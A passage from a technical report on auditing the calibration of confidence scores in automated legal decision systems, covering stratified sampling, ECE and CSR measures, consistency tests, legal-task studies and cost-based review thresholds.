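Suppose 90% of drafts are right, and the second model accepts 97% of the right drafts and 60% of the wrong ones. It passes most of the errors even though 91% of its verdicts are correct. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Even under ideal assumptions, only 6 pairings needed fewer human checks than a plain random audit. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5, yet the method needed about four times as many human checks as the plain audit.

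### Reweighting the results

In the agency's sample, the checkers find 80 errors in the lowest confidence band, 50 in the middle one and 12 in the highest. That is 142 errors in 600 files, or 24%, but the agency checked one in five of the low-confidence drafts and only one in 35 of the high-confidence ones. To correct for this uneven sampling, it multiplies each band's error count by the inverse of that band's checking rate, a method that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes for medical tests.

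| Coefficient | Drafts | Checked | Wrong | Drafts per checked file | Estimated wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| 70–90% | 2,000 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 90–100% | 7,000 | 200 | 12 | 35 | 420 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 142 | | 1,320 |

The estimated error rate is 13.2%, a little over half the raw figure. Choi and colleagues point out that this works even if the coefficient is uncalibrated, because it only sorts the drafts into groups. The agency does need to pick drafts at random within each group.

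The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of a sum over the bands. Each band adds the square of the same weight, its share of all drafts, multiplied by p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the band's error rate and n is the number of its drafts checked. Here the margin is about 2.7 percentage points, so the overall error rate probably lies between 10.5% and 16%.

That margin depends on how the agency divides its checks among the bands. Choi and colleagues simulated thousands of audits of GPT-5.5's answers, each with 200 checks. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal numbers of checks per band and 2.46 with numbers proportional to band size. Most answers fell into a few bands, so an equal split put many checks in bands that hardly affected the total. In the agency's audit, proportional numbers (60, 120 and 420) would cut the margin only from 2.7 points to 2.5, but would more than double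 the checks on drafts that might otherwise go unread.

### The reliability diagram and the ECE

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct rulings on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The agency needs one point per band. It can calculate the average confidence from the coefficients of all the band's drafts in its log, and take the share of correct drafts from the audit.

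| Coefficient | Average coefficient | Share right | 95% interval | Gap | Share of drafts | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 62% | 60% | 53.1–66.5% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 70–90% | 82% | 75% | 68.6–80.5% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| 90–100% | 97% | 94% | 89.8–96.5% | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.021 |

Adding up the last column gives an expected calibration error of 0.037. Each band must be weighted by its share of all drafts, not its share of the sample. Because the sample has 200 files from each band, weighting by sample share would give the unweighted average, 0.040. In other audits the difference could be much larger.

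The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better near 0% and 100% than the usual plus-or-minus rule. With p as the share right, n as the number checked and z = 1.96, the two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

The average coefficient in the lowest band, 62%, falls inside its interval, so the audit gives no reason to doubt it. In the other two bands, the average lies above the interval, which is evidence of overconfidence, though in the highest band it is only just above.

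In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) plotted agreement among 50 repeated answers against accuracy on hard science questions. For GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the majority answer was right only 52% of the time when at least 80% of the answers agreed.

An ECE needs to be compared with the value expected from chance alone, because chance produces gaps even in a perfectly calibrated system. With 200 checks in each of these bands, that value would average about 0.014. If an agency checked only 20 files in a band where 90% of decisions were actually correct, the average gap would be about 0.05. A small audit can therefore make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated, and a raw ECE from 100 files is not comparable with one from 10,000.

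### How many error-free rulings support a 1% claim

The overall error rate matters less for automation than the error rate among rulings that will be issued without human review. Suppose an agency wants to claim that at most 1% of those rulings are wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly drawn rulings would be 0.99 to the power n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So if the agency checks 299 rulings drawn at random from this group and finds no errors, it can make the claim with 95% confidence.

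| Claimed maximum error rate | Error-free rulings needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same calculation, if 11% of rulings were wrong, 25 random checks would still find no errors about 5% of the time, so a short run of successes proves little. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on the error rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use this "rule of 3" to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. Each subgroup needs its own sample, so an agency that wants the 1% guarantee separately for claims with and without a lawyer needs 299 error-free rulings of each kind.

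If the agency finds one error, it can still support the 1% claim, but it needs 473 checked rulings. With two errors, it needs 628. The agency should set the number of checks in advance and plan for more than 299, because a system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 rulings.

An agency that looks at the results every week and stops as soon as they are good enough will overstate its confidence, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the auditor looks. It also gives a rule for choosing what to check next, which favours groups in proportion to the number of unchecked records times √(e(1 − e)), where e is the predicted error rate. After the first 600 checks, this rule would direct about 58% of the agency's further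 checks to the highest band, because that band contains most of the unchecked drafts, even though errors are rare there.

### What the ECE hides

The ECE depends on where the auditor draws the bands. The system in the earlier example marks 500 rulings 99% and 500 rulings 81%, with 450 right in each batch. If a single band covers 80–100%, the average coefficient and the accuracy are both 90%, and the ECE is zero because the overconfidence at 99% cancels the underconfidence at 81%. If the auditor splits the band at 90%, each half has a gap of nine points and the ECE is 0.09. Narrower bands reduce this cancelling but leave fewer rulings in each band, so chance produces larger gaps.

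Pooling different kinds of decision can have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues tested AI agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. An agency whose drafts cover liability, damages and costs should therefore calculate separate figures for each.

The ECE also treats a four-point gap as equally serious at every confidence level. If 56% of 1,000 rulings marked 60% are right, there are 440 errors where the reviewer expected 400. If 95% of 1,000 rulings marked 99% are right, there are 50 errors where the reviewer expected 10. Both sets have an ECE of 0.04, but the second has five times as many errors as a reviewer who trusted the coefficient would expect, and probably nobody would have read those rulings.

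### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose a measure that gives more weight to confident errors. The Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) is

CSR = (1/N) × the sum of 1/(1 − c) over all wrong rulings,

where N is the number of checked rulings and c the coefficient of each wrong one. An error at 60% adds 2.5 to the sum, and an error at 99% adds 100. For a calibrated system the ratio should be close to 1, because errors at 99% are then rare enough to offset their weight. In the example with equal ECEs, the rulings marked 60% have a CSR of 1.1 and those marked 99% have a CSR of 5. A calibrated system would need about five times as many rulings to produce that many errors at 99%. The measure needs no bands, and it gives about 5.3 for the system with coefficients of 99% and 81%, whose ECE was zero in the wide band.

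Martin-Maroto and colleagues test whether a ratio above 1 could be luck by comparing its distance from 1 with the standard deviation expected under perfect calibration, √(Σ c/(1 − c)) ÷ N, summed over all checked rulings. For the 1,000 rulings marked 60%, the standard deviation is 0.039, so a CSR of 1.1 is 2.6 standard deviations above 1. They convert that distance into a "risk probability", here 99.5%, which means that a calibrated system would produce a ratio this high only about 0.5% of the time. The name is misleading, because the figure isn't the probability that the system is overconfident.

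They also applied the measure to 15 datasets, none of them legal, using a standard classifier. The CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on only 2 of the datasets without recalibration, and on 10 after recalibration by isotonic regression. This method replaces scores with the accuracy observed in ranges of similar scores. It can assign a confidence of exactly 100% to a range in which the calibration files happened to contain no errors, even though 25 error-free cases, for example, don't show that the error rate is zero.

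The CSR is undefined if any coefficient is exactly 100%, and a single error can dominate it. If an agency checks 300 rulings marked 99.9% and finds one error, the CSR is 3.3, but a perfectly calibrated system would produce at least one error in 26% of such audits. Calculating that chance with the normal curve used for the risk probability would give only 10%. Martin-Maroto and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied small samples in detail.

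In the CSR too, overconfidence in some rulings can cancel out underconfidence in others. Suppose half the rulings have a coefficient of 99% and 1.5% of them are wrong, while the other half have a coefficient of 60% and 20% of them are wrong. The CSR is exactly 1, although the 99% rulings contain 1.5 times as many errors as their coefficient implies. It is safer to calculate the ratio for each band as well. The agency's highest band has an average coefficient of 97%, so its ratio is 0.06 ÷ 0.03 = 2.

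### When the cases or the law change

An audit measures calibration only for the period from which the agency took its files. A system might mark every ruling 95% but be right in 97% of ordinary cases and only 77% of unusual ones. It looks well calibrated while nine in ten cases are ordinary, because 95% of its rulings are right overall. If unusual cases rise to four in ten, only 89% of its rulings will be right. Its error rate will have more than doubled, from 5% to 11%, although its accuracy on each kind of case has not changed.

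A change in the law can be harder to notice, because the files look the same as before. Continuous sampling helps detect its effect on errors, but slowly. An agency that checks 25 high-confidence rulings a month and finds no errors will have 300 error-free checks after a year, enough to support a claimed error rate of 1%. But if a new statute took effect ten months into that year, only the last 50 checks bear on it, and those are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. After a known change, the agency should start a new count and immediately check more files.

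### Tests that need no reference outcome

Some errors can be found without deciding what the right ruling is. If two files differ only in a legally irrelevant detail, they should have the same outcome, so when the system rules differently on them, at least one ruling is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to a chess program that plays better than any human. Swapping the two sides' positions should not change how the program rates each position for the player who holds it. The ratings almost never differed, but in rare cases they differed by a lot.

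An agency can test an automated legal decision system by swapping the parties' names while keeping their roles and the facts the same. Suppose it runs 500 files both ways, each with two possible outcomes, and the winning side changes in 40. One ruling in each of those 40 pairs must be wrong, so at least 40 of the 1,000 rulings, or 4%, are errors. The other 460 pairs could be right both times or wrong both times, so the test gives a minimum error rate but no useful maximum.

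An even simpler test is to repeat the identical question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models from 2024 each of their 500 questions 20 times, with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them, but the answers in each pair gave different weight to the arguments. The questions came from hard cases on which the original judges had split, so the conflicts may partly reflect how close the questions were.

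The result of a rewording test depends on which facts the tester rewords. Fluri and colleagues tested an older classifier by rewording facts in human-rights cases. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only in cases that were already near 50%, but rewording the fact with the most weight in the model changed half of the "no violation" predictions. Someone also has to confirm that the new wording preserves the legal content. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retelling a personal dispute from another perspective changed 21–27% of verdicts, but a new narrator can also lead a reader to infer different facts.

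A system that always dismisses the claim would pass every one of these tests, so testers also need edits that should change the ruling or move it in a known direction. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases the model refused bail, then granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests Chinese criminal cases with both edits that should change the outcome and edits that should not. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its choice of statutes when a material fact changed. Inserting misleading material, such as inapplicable statutes or instructions to reach a particular verdict, left its choice unchanged in only 6% of cases. Those insertions were deliberate attacks, so the 6% figure is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary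 rewording.

Passing the test does not establish accuracy, and neither does agreement among repeated answers. In Ding's tests, GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more consistently than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, with average agreement of 89% against 82%, but its majority answer was right slightly less often, at 48% against 52%.

Similar tests can be used on the coefficient itself. If the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 110%, at least one of them is off by five points or more. Random variation between runs may explain part of such a gap, so Li and colleagues estimated that variation by asking Jev every question twice. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to a total that differed from 100% by 6.4 points on average, about five times what the variation between runs would explain.

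A tester can also write questions whose correct probability follows from the text, such as the chance of drawing a red ball when the question gives the counts. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, put 365 questions of this type to Jev in different formats. Its yes/no probabilities were off by 8 points on average, but its probabilities for a choice between "true" and "false" were off by 24. A single choice question makes the probabilities add up to 100% without making them accurate, so an agency should run its audit in the format it will use. A good score on these questions would show that the model can report a probability when it can work one out from the text, but the text of a contract dispute almost never allows this.

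## What tests on legal tasks have found

Researchers test confidence on legal tasks by comparing it with outcomes that courts or lawyers have recorded. Many studies measure how accurately software predicts these outcomes, but far fewer check the confidence attached to each prediction. The most direct tests of recent language models date from August and October 2026.

### Two language models on human rights cases

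The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the statements of facts from the court's judgments and withheld the outcomes. Each model estimated the probability that the court had found at least one violation. It also scored each paragraph of the facts from 0 to 1 for how strongly that paragraph pointed to a violation.

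The court found a violation in 89.8% of the 1,000 cases in the test set, so a program that always answered "violation" would be right about 90% of the time. Saka therefore tested the models on a sample of 100 cases with a violation and 100 without.

| Probability used | AUROC, Opus 4.8 | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | ECE, Opus 4.8 | ECE, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own estimate for the case | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.158 | 0.205 |
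| Average of its paragraph scores | not reported | not reported | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| Paragraph scores combined by formal rules | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.457 | 0.463 |

The AUROC here measures how well the models separate cases with a violation from cases without one. If one of each is picked at random, GPT-5.5 gives the case with a violation a higher probability 85% of the time. Opus 4.8 did much worse at a different task, separating right answers from wrong ones. Even among the most confident tenth of its answers, fewer than 90% were right.

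The models' own estimates missed the observed frequencies by about 16 and 21 percentage points on average. Some of that is chance, because with 200 cases spread evenly over ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated system would miss by about 7 points (an ECE of 0.07). The Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.197 and 0.207, and a program that answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The balanced sample also affects the ECE. A model that had learned how often this court finds violations would reasonably start from a high probability, and its estimates would look inflated on a sample where only half the cases had a violation. Saka doesn't report the models' calibration on the court's actual mix of cases, where the ECE could be smaller or larger.

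A much simpler program separated the outcomes equally well. It learned from 9,000 earlier cases which words tend to appear when the court finds a violation, and it reached an AUROC of 0.837. One possible reason is that the statement of facts comes from the judgment itself. Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, point out that such statements are often not final until the outcome is known, so their wording may reflect it. A reviewer with a new file has no such statement. These judgments may also have been in the language models' training data, as Saka acknowledges.

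Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI vendor, and argues that such systems are useful mainly for choosing which cases to send to a person. That conclusion serves a vendor's interests, but the poor result for combined scores is evidence against a design that Saka says is promoted in product literature.

### How nine paragraph scores became 12%

The formal rules tripled the calibration error for Opus 4.8 and more than doubled it for GPT-5.5. One of them, Bayesian odds, starts with the odds implied by the base rate and multiplies them by a ratio for each paragraph. With b as the base rate and p as the paragraph's score, the ratio is

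(p ÷ b) ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − b)).

A paragraph therefore raises the odds of a violation only if its score is above the base rate, which Saka set at 0.898.

In one of the cases, an elderly man had a child with a married woman and saw the child regularly until the mother wanted to move abroad. The national courts rejected his paternity claim as out of time, without considering why he had delayed or what was best for the child. The human rights court found a violation. Opus 4.8 put the probability at 70%, and its scores for the nine paragraphs averaged 0.79. The formula used those scores as follows:

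| Paragraph score | Paragraphs | Each multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.58 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.97 | 2 | 3.67 |

Together the nine ratios multiply the odds by about 0.0156. The starting odds are 0.898 ÷ 0.102, or 8.8 to 1, so the final odds are 0.137 to 1, a probability of 12.1%. Opus 4.8 had scored all nine paragraphs above 0.5, but the formula counted five of them as evidence against a violation.

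Changing the base rate to 50% would not have fixed this. The same nine scores would then give odds of about five million to one in favour of a violation, because the formula treats each paragraph as independent evidence. But the paragraphs are all parts of one account, and several describe the same refusal by the national courts. Saka weakened the paragraphs' combined effect by dividing its logarithm by the square root of the number of paragraphs, and got a more sensible 68.8%. The plain average of the scores, 79.1%, was also on the correct side of 50%.

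Saka writes that the high base rate moves probabilities towards the majority outcome, but in the paternity case the formula moved them the other way. Saka also reports that the formula gave 96% of cases a probability of exactly zero. If nearly every case in a balanced sample gets a probability close to zero, the expected calibration error (ECE) approaches 0.50, which would explain an ECE of about 0.46.

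The other rule, Dempster-Shafer combination, allows part of each paragraph's weight to remain unassigned to any outcome. When Saka applied it to the word-based scores for all 1,000 cases, the AUROC fell to 0.541, barely better than chance. The rule produced a definite outcome in only a small share of cases, and about three-quarters of those outcomes were wrong. Combining scores for separate findings into one coefficient can therefore ruin usable scores.

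### When the right authority is missing

Lawyers and judges also need to know whether a cited case supports the point it is cited for. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case with the court's short description of what that case held removed, and a system has to pick that description from five candidates.

Demir added a sixth option, "none", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that every listed holding was wrong. The test covered four decision models and six language models that write text, mostly cheaper versions running with little reasoning.

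| System | Kind | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Text | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Text | 65.1% | 7.7% |
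| GPT-6 Luna | Text | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks partly because it answered "none" so often. Accuracy on the ordinary version of the task was a poor predictor of how often a model would pick a wrong holding when the right one was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider both scored about 88% on the ordinary version, but pplx-decider made this mistake far more often.

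In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. When no holding was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items.

An average confidence of 0.91 on wrong answers indicates miscalibration only if there are too many wrong answers, since even a calibrated system is wrong on 9% of the answers it marks 91%. If 31% of the pilot items lacked a correct holding, as in the full set, GPT-6 Luna picked a wrong holding on about 190 of them. A calibrated system that marked every answer 91% would make that many mistakes in about 2,100 answers, but the pilot had only 1,000. The confidence scores were still somewhat informative, because discarding picks below 0.90 removed many of the wrong ones.

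Training on similar items greatly improved calibration. The ECE of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 0.504 to 0.025 after it was trained on 10,000 items with Jev's probabilities, and to 0.023 when it was trained on the same number with the correct answers. Despite similar calibration, the version trained on correct answers was right 75% of the time, compared with 64% for the version trained on Jev's probabilities.

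Some of the models could choose the right holding from the citation alone. In a separate check on 406 items, Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 74% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. However, replacing the names and citations with invented ones lowered the models' accuracy by no more than 5.7 points, so their accuracy did not depend on recognising the case.

To choose a holding, the system only has to match a passage with a sentence, and the right answer already exists in a published opinion. Deciding a case requires a judge to find the facts, choose the rule and apply it. Demir's figures are therefore relevant to checking the citations in a draft ruling, but provide little evidence about confidence in its outcome.

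### Jev on contracts and consumer terms

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested Jev on contracts in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. They used 123 contracts with 17 statements about each, for example about whether a party may copy confidential information. The task was to classify each statement as supported by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. Jev matched the annotators' answers 77.4% of the time, compared with 81.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten models.

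The study measured accuracy and consistency, not the calibration of Jev's probabilities. But it did test agreement among repeated answers, which some systems turn into a confidence coefficient. For 93 of the contracts, Zhang and colleagues asked each of four models about one statement twelve times, varying which other statements the model saw and answered. Jev gave the same answer all twelve times for 84 statements. A coefficient based on agreement would have been 100% for all 84, but only 67 of the answers (80%) were right. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times for 76 statements, and 70 of those answers (92%) were right.

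In 13 of Jev's 17 persistent mistakes, the contract didn't address the statement, but Jev answered that the contract supported or contradicted it. In a dispute about what a contract requires, that mistake could create an obligation the parties never agreed to.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on 37 datasets, two of which concern legal terms. One of these, AGB-DE, tests whether a model can identify clauses in German consumer terms that are void under German law. About 37 of its 755 clauses (4.9%) are void. Jev's ECE was 0.264 and its AUROC 0.784. If its probabilities were too high throughout, they averaged about 31%, implying about 236 void clauses.

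Qwen3.8-27B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.070 on the same clauses, but with a cut-off of 50% it flagged none of them as void. It was right 95% of the time because 95% of the clauses were not void, but it missed every clause that was.

The other dataset, UNFAIR-ToS, asks about eight types of unfair clause in online terms of service. Jev ranked the clauses almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.994, but its probabilities were too high for a 50% cut-off. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled examples to choose new cut-offs, which raised Jev's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unfair clauses found. The same method did not help on AGB-DE, because Jev's probabilities there did not separate the classes well.

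Jev's calibration looks much better on general material. On 22 datasets where it chose one answer from a list, such as the topic of a news story, its pooled ECE was 0.028. TypeSafe AI could truthfully advertise that figure to a consumer agency that wants to know whether a clause is void, even though Jev's calibration error on that question is more than nine times as large.

### One rule in different words

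The wording of a legal test may also change how often a system applies it correctly. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TypedBench*, using invented business documents whose correct answers follow from a stated rule. None are legal documents, but one task resembles applying a statutory formula. The system gives a customer's request 0, 1 or 2 points for urgency, adds a point if the customer is angry and another if the customer belongs to a premium tier, and caps the total at 4.

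Sharma and colleagues worded this rule six ways without changing its meaning and tested each version on the same 500 requests. Jev's accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6%. If an agency audits a system with one wording and finds 95% of its rulings right, accuracy could still drop by more than 20 points when someone rewrites the instruction in plainer language, even if the law and the cases stay the same.

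Jev's answers on this task were right more often than its probabilities implied, so its confidence was too low. On another task, recognising attempts to misuse a chatbot, its confidence was too high. The developer therefore needs to measure and correct Jev's confidence separately for each question.

Another experiment removed a fact that the answer depended on. Without the line stating the customer's tier, two priority levels fitted the request equally well, so neither should have received a probability above 50%. Jev still gave the level it chose an average probability of 89%. A legal file can lack a decisive fact in the same way, for example if nobody has submitted the notice that determines whether a claim was filed in time. A high coefficient does not show that the file contains everything needed for a ruling.

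### What the earlier studies measured

The earlier studies used smaller models, but some measured things the 2026 tests leave out. In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) compared a model's confidence with that of lawyers. They collected about 10,800 complaints from US class actions, in which one claimant sues on behalf of many, and trained models to predict whether the claimants would win. A complaint starts a lawsuit, so its wording can't reveal the result the way a judgment's statement of facts might.

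Semo and colleagues compared a model called Longformer with legal experts at predicting the outcomes of lawsuits. The model was right 63% of the time. The experts, who predicted a random subset of the cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, were right 53% of the time. Plots of confidence against accuracy showed that the model was better calibrated. However, the researchers counted every settlement as a win and every uncontested dismissal as a loss, and these made up about 91% of the cases. The study therefore mostly measured confidence about how lawsuits end rather than how judges rule.

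Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, used the judges' votes at the European Court of Human Rights. They had LegalBERT, a small language model trained on legal texts, predict whether the court had found a violation of each article the applicant relied on. Its ECE was 23.75%. Temperature scaling, the one-setting correction fitted on separate cases, reduced this to 2.99%.

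On the 112 findings where the judges had split, the ECE after the correction was 8.02%. Part of that may be chance, because even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 7 points if those findings fell evenly into four bands with 60% right in each.

Xu and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities with the share of judges who voted each way. After temperature scaling, the average gap fell from 41 to 28 points on split votes but rose from 25 to 37 on unanimous ones. Scaling brought the probabilities closer to the model's actual success rate but, in most cases, further from the judges' votes. Both can happen at once. If seven judges all find a violation in cases where the model is right 70% of the time, the calibrated coefficient for matching the court is 70%, while the vote share is 100%.

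Xu and colleagues tried to bring the model's coefficients closer to the judges' vote shares by training it on those shares instead of the final decisions. On split votes, this reduced the average distance between coefficient and vote share by less than half a point, so a developer who wants a coefficient to show how many judges would agree with a ruling cannot assume that training on their votes is enough.

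Santosh and colleagues studied how reliably models give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, using cases from the same court. For each of three tasks, they tested all 80 combinations of five pre-trained models, four ways of calculating confidence and four ways of training. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with parts switched off, ranked answers better than a single softmax probability. Penalizing the model during training for ranking a wrong answer above a right one also improved the ranking. A penalty based on the ECE made both the ranking and the predictions worse.

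The researchers describe larger models as more accurate but overconfident. However, the measures they report, such as AUROC, use confidence only to rank the answers, so they can't detect whether it is inflated.

### What happens on another docket

The largest improvements in these tests came from fitting a model to cases like the ones it was tested on. Temperature scaling, fitted to cases from the same court in the preceding years, cut LegalBERT's calibration error to about an eighth. Training on items with holdings removed in the same way as in the test items cut Qwen3-8B's error to about a twentieth. A court with a different mix of cases can't use either result to predict the error it would see.

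The effect of a different mix can be calculated if the cases that end each way keep the same features and only their proportions change. The odds of an outcome on the new docket are then

old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated on a balanced sample like Saka's, where the base-rate odds of a violation are 1. A court then uses it on a docket where 89.8% of cases involve a violation, so the base-rate odds are 8.8. If the system gives a case a 30% probability of violation, it drafts "no violation" with a coefficient of 70%. That 30% is equivalent to odds of 0.43 on the sample. On the docket, the odds are 8.8 times higher, or 3.8, which is a 79% probability of violation. Only 21% of such drafts would be right.

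| Draft and coefficient | Right when 50% of cases are violations | Right when 89.8% are | Right when 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, 90% | 90% | 99% | 69% |
| Violation, 70% | 70% | 95% | 37% |
| No violation, 70% | 70% | 21% | 90% |
| No violation, 90% | 90% | 51% | 97% |

On the docket with many violations, a draft that rejects the complaint with 90% confidence is wrong about half the time. Such drafts would be rare, so the overall error rate could still be low, but each of these mistakes would reject the complaint of an applicant whose rights the state had violated.

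The share of missing authorities in Demir's test has a similar effect. Demir set it at 31%, and 55% of Jev's "none" answers were right. If only 5% of 1,000 citations in a court's draft rulings lacked a correct holding among the options, and Jev made both kinds of mistake at the same rates, it would answer "none" for about 35 of the 50 citations with no correct holding and about 249 of the other 950. Only about 12% of its "none" answers would then be right.

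A change in the base rate does less harm when the answer is clear from the text. Sharma and colleagues changed the share of angry customers in their data from 20% to 50% and then 80%. Jev's average probability of anger was 23%, 50% and 77%, and it classified every message correctly each time. The English version of Laya, an open decision model that read the messages less reliably, fell from 92% accuracy to 60%. A change in the base rate may also do little harm when the question is whether a contract contains an arbitration clause. It is more likely to reduce accuracy on contested rulings, because similar facts can lead to either outcome.

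An agency that knows its own base rate can use the formula to correct the coefficients, but only if the proportions of outcomes are all that changed. If its docket shifts from simple unpaid invoices to disputes about defective work, the facts behind each outcome change too, and the agency has to check rulings from the new docket. None of these studies checked rulings from a system in use by a court, agency or arbitral institution. They scored systems on existing datasets or invented documents, so they give no error rate for rulings that a reviewer has received.

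## When a coefficient should send a ruling to a person

An agency that has audited its coefficients on its own docket still has to decide which rulings a person should read. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, describes the four possible results of that choice. Releasing a ruling without review does no harm if the ruling is right, but lets the error do its harm if the ruling is wrong. Sending a ruling to a reviewer takes the reviewer's time, which can prevent the error if the ruling is wrong but changes nothing if it is right.

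In the study, the cost of a review is the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate. The cost of an error is harder to estimate, partly because the agency pays for reviews while the parties bear most of the harm from errors. An agency that counts only its own expenses will therefore review too few rulings.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an error costs $5,000 and a review costs $100. If reviewers catch every error, reviewing 1,000 rulings costs as much as 20 errors, so it pays off only if more than 20 of the rulings are wrong. The agency should therefore review any ruling whose probability of error exceeds 2%. If the coefficients are calibrated, those are the rulings with a coefficient below 98%.

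Real reviewers miss errors, and they sometimes turn a right ruling into a wrong one. Let e be the error probability, k the share of errors that reviewers catch, s the share of right rulings that they spoil, and r the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, here 0.02. On average, reviewing a ruling prevents k × e errors and creates s × (1 − e) new ones. It pays off when the difference exceeds r, that is, when

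e > (r + s) ÷ (k + s).

| Reviewers | Threshold | Errors in 1,000 rulings at the threshold | Caught | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every error | 2% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Catch half the errors | 4% | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Catch half and spoil 1% of right rulings | 5.9% | 59 | 29 | 9 |

In each row, 1,000 reviews remove a net 20 errors, which is just enough to justify doing them. The formula oddly implies that an agency with worse reviewers should send them fewer rulings, though it might do better to improve the reviewing. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in companies, treats human review as part of the system under test.

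*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a slightly different rule by assuming that a fixed share of rulings is still wrong after review. This assumption suits a judge who ignores the draft and decides the case afresh. Review is then worthwhile when e exceeds r plus the judge's own error rate. If r is 2%, a judge who errs in 5% of cases should take over rulings with an error probability above 7%.

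Under both rules, a ruling can go unreviewed even when it is certainly wrong. This happens, for example, if the dispute concerns $80 and a review costs $100. Few courts would accept that result, which suggests that the harm from an error should include more than the money in dispute.

### When the coefficient is wrong

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that if confidence is calibrated and review is perfect, a threshold of r leads to lower losses than any other. It also shows that losses rise as confidence becomes more biased in either direction.

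Suppose a system marks 1,000 rulings 99%, but only 95% of them are right. If the agency reviews only rulings with a stated error risk above 2%, it releases them all. The 50 errors cost $250,000, at $5,000 each, while reviewing every ruling would have cost $100,000. If the system instead marks the rulings 95%, but 99% of them are right, the agency spends $100,000 reviewing them all to prevent ten errors that would have cost $50,000.

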